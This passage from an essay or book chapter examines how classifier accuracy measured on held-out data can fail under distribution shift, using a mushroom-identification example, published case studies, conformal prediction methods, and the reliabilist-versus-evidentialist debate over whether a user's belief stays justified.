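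Dependence does the most harm when it connects the test set to the training set. Having fifty photos of each test mushroom only makes the 2% error estimate less precise. But if some of those photos are in the training set and others are in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognizing individual mushrooms, and the 2% will underestimate its error rate on mushrooms it has never seen.

### Reweighting the test errors

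Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of photographs of common species and 11% of photographs of rare ones. On a test set with 9,000 photographs of common species and 1,000 of rare ones, it made 90 and 110 errors respectively, for an overall error rate of 2%. If half the photographs it classifies after deployment show rare species, the error rate rises to 6%.

Developers who know the new mix can get this figure from the old test. They weight each test photograph by its group's share in use divided by that group's share in the test set. A photograph of a common species counts as 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and one of a rare species as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 errors on common species count as 50 and the 110 on rare species as 550, which gives 600 weighted errors in 10,000.

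The new estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the 1,000 rare photographs. Its margin is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 points for the original estimate of 2%. The estimate also relies on the error rate within each group being unchanged. If the developers make that assumption but don't know the new mix, they can say only that the overall error rate is between 1% and 11%.

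A more general bound uses the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The probability of any set of photographs, including the set that the classifier mislabels, can rise by at most this distance. Here the distance is 0.4, because 40% of the photographs have moved from common to rare species, so the bound is 2% + 40% = 42%, seven times the true figure. The bound is this loose because it ignores what the test showed about rare species and allows for the classifier being wrong about all the additional photographs. However, it would still hold if those photographs showed a poisonous lookalike or a species nobody had seen before, provided the distance was still 0.4. Calculating the bound requires knowing the distance, which photographs without labels don't reveal when the link has changed.

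### A species absent from training

No choice of weights helps with a species that the test set doesn't contain. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a classifier for freshwater insects, whose species indicate which pollutants have been in a stream. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 such species, and nets also bring up leaves and trash.

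Reweighting can imitate a stream with any mix of the 54 groups, but it can't account for a fifty-fifth, because the test set has no specimens of that group to weight. The classifier will also misname every insect from the new group, since it can output only the 54 known names. If it still misnames 10% of familiar insects, its error rate is 19% in a stream where a tenth of the insects are new and 55% where half are.

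The mushroom classifier has only two labels, so it can be right about a new species by luck. If 5% of photographs show new species and the error rate on the rest is still 2%, the overall error rate is between 1.9% and 6.9%. That range may be narrow enough for the developers, but a forager holding one of the new species has no known error rate to rely on, because the rate for those species could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

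The classifier could try to reject new species. In 2011, a simple estimate put the insect system's equal error rate at 20%, meaning it would reject 20% of familiar insects and accept 20% of new ones. If 100 of 1,000 insects were new, it would accept 740, and 20 of those would be new and therefore misnamed. If 500 were new, it would accept 500, and 100 of those would be new. So even with rejection, the error rate among accepted insects depends on how many are new. Dietterich concluded that the classifier wasn't usable until someone solved this problem.

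He also suggests why it is hard. Networks learn features that distinguish the known classes, and a new object scores low mainly because it lacks those features. An elephant with wings would still pass as an elephant, and a new mushroom with every feature of a chanterelle and an odd ring on its stem could pass as a chanterelle.

Detection of unknown species has improved a great deal. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on additional species to learn the boundary between each known species and its unknown relatives. On a different collection of insects, it scored 98.4% at separating unknown species from known ones, where guessing gives 50%. The method seems to depend on the additional species resembling the ones that turn up later, which is a further assumption about the unseen cases.

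### Cases where accuracy did not carry over

The clearest recent measurement comes from two disused mines in Germany. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to work out where a person is underground from the magnetic readings of a smartphone. They measured precision, the share of a model's reports of a given place that are correct, averaged over all the places. In the older mine, they trained 112 model designs in three ways and compared the median results:

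- 0.992 when they split all the recordings at random into training and test data;
- 0.797 when the test data came from a phone that was absent from training;
- 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were absent from training.

Dependence between cases explains part of the first figure. Each case was a stretch of readings up to 14 seconds long, and a new one could begin every fiftieth of a second, so neighbouring stretches were 99.86% identical. A random split therefore put near-copies of most test cases into the training set. The random split was also no help in choosing a model. Once Platte and colleagues left out one kind of input that failed everywhere, a design's score on the random split didn't predict its score with a new phone or person.

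The researchers returned after 34 months with a newer phone and a person whose recordings had not been used for training. Parts of the mine were closed, leaving 42 of the 95 original locations. With the best kind of input, median precision on those locations was 0.422, down from 0.656 in the earlier test with an unfamiliar person but still far above the 0.024 expected from guessing. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the original markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions.

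Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025) provide a modern version of Dietterich's problem in *AquaMonitor*. They photographed over 43,000 invertebrates that a Finnish monitoring programme had collected from lakes and that expert taxonomists had identified under a microscope. Their best model was 98.8% accurate on the 42 most common groups when they mixed the specimens from 2021 and 2022. It was 88.2% accurate on the 85 groups found in both years when they trained it on 2021 specimens and tested it on 2022 specimens.

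The second test included rarer groups, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but the results for single groups are. The model correctly identified over 99% of specimens of the water louse *Asellus aquaticus* in both tests. For Tanypodinae, a group of midges, that share fell from 97% to 10%. The mixed test used more training specimens, which may account for some of the drop. The 88.2% also excludes 72 specimens from 24 groups that appeared only in 2022, which the model could not have identified correctly.

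The mix of species in photographs of real Danish mushrooms also changes from year to year. In *FungiTastic*, Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) trained models on photographs submitted to the Atlas of Danish Fungi up to 2021 and tested them on photographs from 2023. The later photographs had different species frequencies and included species missing from the training data. The best model named the correct species in about 70% of photographs of known species. Without a random split for comparison, we can't tell how many of the errors come from the change of year. Using the habitat, the month and what the mushroom was growing on raised one model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so a forager has useful evidence that isn't in her photograph.

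Models also did poorly on rare classes in a study of animals photographed by automatic cameras. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) reports 99.4% accuracy on held-out pictures from the study's own collection, but a "catastrophic predictive breakdown" for rare species under severe shift. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version, reports that the best model was 52.6% accurate on pictures from another collection.

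Sometimes people cause the change on purpose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors of faked media on fakes that had circulated in 2024. On average, a standard measure of the detectors' performance was 45% to 50% lower than on the academic data sets first used to test them, and many did no better than guessing. After further training, three detectors reached accuracies of 61% to 69%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one of these approaches to 81% by tuning it better, so some of the remaining gap was due to poor tuning.

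### Cases where it largely did

Since 2019, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a total of 4,537 images at random from 45 sites, sampling about once a quarter for four and a half years, and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. Among images clear enough to grade, the system recognized 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the others. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough to send those patients to a doctor. The system performed similarly in earlier studies.

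This is the kind of check the mushroom developers would need, though it has weaknesses. The sample left out images the graders couldn't agree on, which are probably the hard ones. Several authors work for Google, which helped develop the system. The training data included images from Indian hospitals, so the shift may have been small.

Not every system that screens for diabetic retinopathy stays accurate in new settings. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several in India, and they detected between 60% and 98% of diseased eyes. Results for other medical models are also mixed. A review, *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, found three studies that tested eye-tumour models on outside data, and the models did about as well there as in their original tests. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization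 in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, however, a simple model for detecting heart murmurs scored 0.69 on its own data and 0.32 on an outside collection, where guessing would give 0.5.

We can't estimate from these cases how often accuracy carries over, because nobody chose them at random. They do show that a model with a high held-out score may or may not stay accurate when the assumption fails.

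### Guarantees that survive, and what they cost

Conformal prediction can use the same weights as the error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that without them, if easy cases are more common in the calibration data than in use, the threshold for including a label is too strict and the sets miss the correct label too often.

In the earlier example, with nine calibration photographs and a target of 80%, the threshold was the eighth smallest score, 0.60. If only the photograph with that score shows a rare species, and the mix of common to rare species changes from 90:10 to 50:50, that photograph counts nine times as much as each of the others. The new photograph also has a weight, which the method places above all the calibration scores because the new photograph's score is unknown.

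1. If the new photograph shows a common species, the total weight is 8 + 9 + 1 = 18, and the threshold must cover 80% of it, or 14.4. The scores up to 0.60 have a weight of 16, so the threshold is 0.60, as before.
2. If it shows a rare species, the total is 8 + 9 + 9 = 26, and the threshold must cover 20.8. All nine calibration photographs together weigh only 17, so no score is high enough, and the set contains both "edible" and "poisonous".

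The method keeps its guarantee for the new mix partly by giving the forager no information about rare species. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the method, which assumes that the link between input and label hasn't changed. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the weights are known. Developers usually have to estimate them. The method also requires that every kind of input met in use could have occurred in the calibration data, which excludes new species. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that this kind of coverage is an average over many repeated experiments, so it has the same limit for a single case as the ordinary guarantee.

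If the developers don't know how the distribution has changed, they can accept a lower guarantee. Ordinary conformal coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance, by the same argument as for the error rate, so a 95% guarantee becomes 55% when the distance is 0.4. *JAWS* (2022) describes a refinement by Barber and colleagues that fixes the weights in advance, for instance with higher weights for recent photographs. The loss of coverage is then bounded but usually not zero. Favouring recent photographs helps when the world changes slowly, but leaves fewer photographs for setting the threshold.

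Online methods need no assumption about the distribution. They adjust the threshold after each case, once the correct label is known. To miss the correct label 5% of the time, the program could raise the threshold by 0.0475 after each miss and lower it by 0.0025 after each success. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 or more admits every label and must come down, while a threshold below 0 admits none and must go up. The threshold therefore stays close to that range, which is possible only if the increases and decreases nearly cancel. After 1,000 photographs, the share of misses is within 2.1 percentage points of 5%, even if an adversary chose the mushrooms.

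This resembles the guarantee for meta-induction and has similar limitations. Someone has to identify each mushroom before the next prediction, and the 5% is an average over time, so all the misses could occur in October or on one species.

Developers can also let the classifier abstain. If it could recognize rare species well enough to decline them all, its error rate on the rest would be 1% whatever the mix, but with a 50:50 mix it would answer only half the time. The Indian eye-screening system declined to grade 20.9% of the images for diabetic retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. It declined 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of the others. Those patients went to a doctor, which meant more work for the clinics and more visits for older patients. Abstention helps less with a poisonous lookalike, because nothing would prompt the classifier to decline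 a clear photograph of what seems to be a common edible mushroom.

### Whether an undetected shift removes justification

Suppose a poisonous species that looks exactly like an edible Danish one reached Denmark this summer without anyone noticing. A Danish forager photographs a mushroom, the model labels it "edible," and she believes the label. A year ago, someone with the same evidence would have been justified. Has she lost that justification because of an event she couldn't have known about?

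For a reliabilist, her justification depends on how often her way of forming beliefs now leads to true ones. Believing the classifier's labels in general may still be very reliable if the newcomer is rare overall, but believing its labels for photographs like hers is not reliable if half the mushrooms that look like hers are now poisonous. Under Buijsman's proposal, which counts only inputs similar to hers, she would lose her justification, but someone photographing an unaffected species would keep theirs even if the overall error rate had tripled.

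A reliabilist could instead judge the process by the conditions in which people came to trust it. She would still be justified, but so would anyone who kept using the classifier for decades after the newcomer had replaced the edible species. Reliability would then no longer depend on how well the classifier works where people use it.

Evidentialists, who hold that justification depends on the evidence a person has, will say that this year's forager is as justified as last year's because their evidence is the same. If this year's mushroom is poisonous, her belief that it is edible is justified but false. If it is edible, her belief is true partly by luck, like Henry's belief about the barn, and she may lack knowledge. She would have a defeater only if she heard about the newcomer.

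Evidentialism can also be the stricter view. She needs evidence that her photograph is like the tested ones, and the label and the 2% don't provide it. She might have such evidence if the developers had checked the classifier in her region last autumn and species rarely arrive within a year. Without any, an evidentialist should say that she isn't justified, even if nothing has changed. The two views therefore disagree in two of the four possible cases.

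| | She has good grounds to expect no important change | She has no such grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Both views: justified | Reliabilist: justified. Evidentialist: not justified |
| An undetected change has made labels like hers unreliable | Reliabilist (local version): not justified. Evidentialist: justified | Both views: not justified |

If justification is what makes a belief reasonable, the evidentialist seems to be right about the forager. It would be strange to say she became unreasonable because of a spore that nobody saw. But a poison centre deciding whether people in her region should use the classifier needs to know whether it is reliable there, and her good reasons for trusting it don't establish that it is.

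For an evidentialist, justification can also differ between people who use the same classifier. A developer who has read about the German mines or the Finnish lakes has a reason to doubt that a held-out score will hold with a new phone or in a new year, and this weakens the developer's justification even if no shift has occurred. The forager may never have heard of such results and may reasonably trust the developers to have checked. If they skipped the check, she could still be justified in believing a label that they were not justified in vouching for.

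Spelda and Stritecky would object that such grounds are circular, but their objection applies whether or not the distribution has shifted. Someone who accepts ordinary inductive evidence can still distinguish a forager whose region the developers checked last year from one whose region nobody has checked.

### Finding out what changed and how often

Monitoring the incoming photographs isn't enough to determine how far the 2% error rate still applies. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that common measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. The developers also need correct labels for some of the incoming photographs, sorted by species. If the error rates are still 1% on common species and 11% on rare ones, only the mix of species has changed, and reweighting the old test results will work. If the error rate within a species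 has risen, the photographs or their relationship to the labels may have changed, and reweighting won't correct the estimate. About 130 new labeled photographs of rare species would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their error rate from 11% to 20%.

The reliabilist and the evidentialist could agree on every error rate and still disagree about the forager, so no such count can decide between them. But both would benefit from knowing how often held-out accuracy carries over to use. Developers could register new classifiers before release, then publish each one's error rates on held-out data and on a random sample from use, whatever the results. If the error in use stayed below twice the held-out error for 70 of 100 registered classifiers that identify wild species, the developers of the next one would have some grounds for expecting a held-out error rate of 2% to stay below 4% in use.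 If it did so for only 20, they would have good reason to tell foragers not to rely on the 2% figure until someone had checked the classifier where the foragers live.
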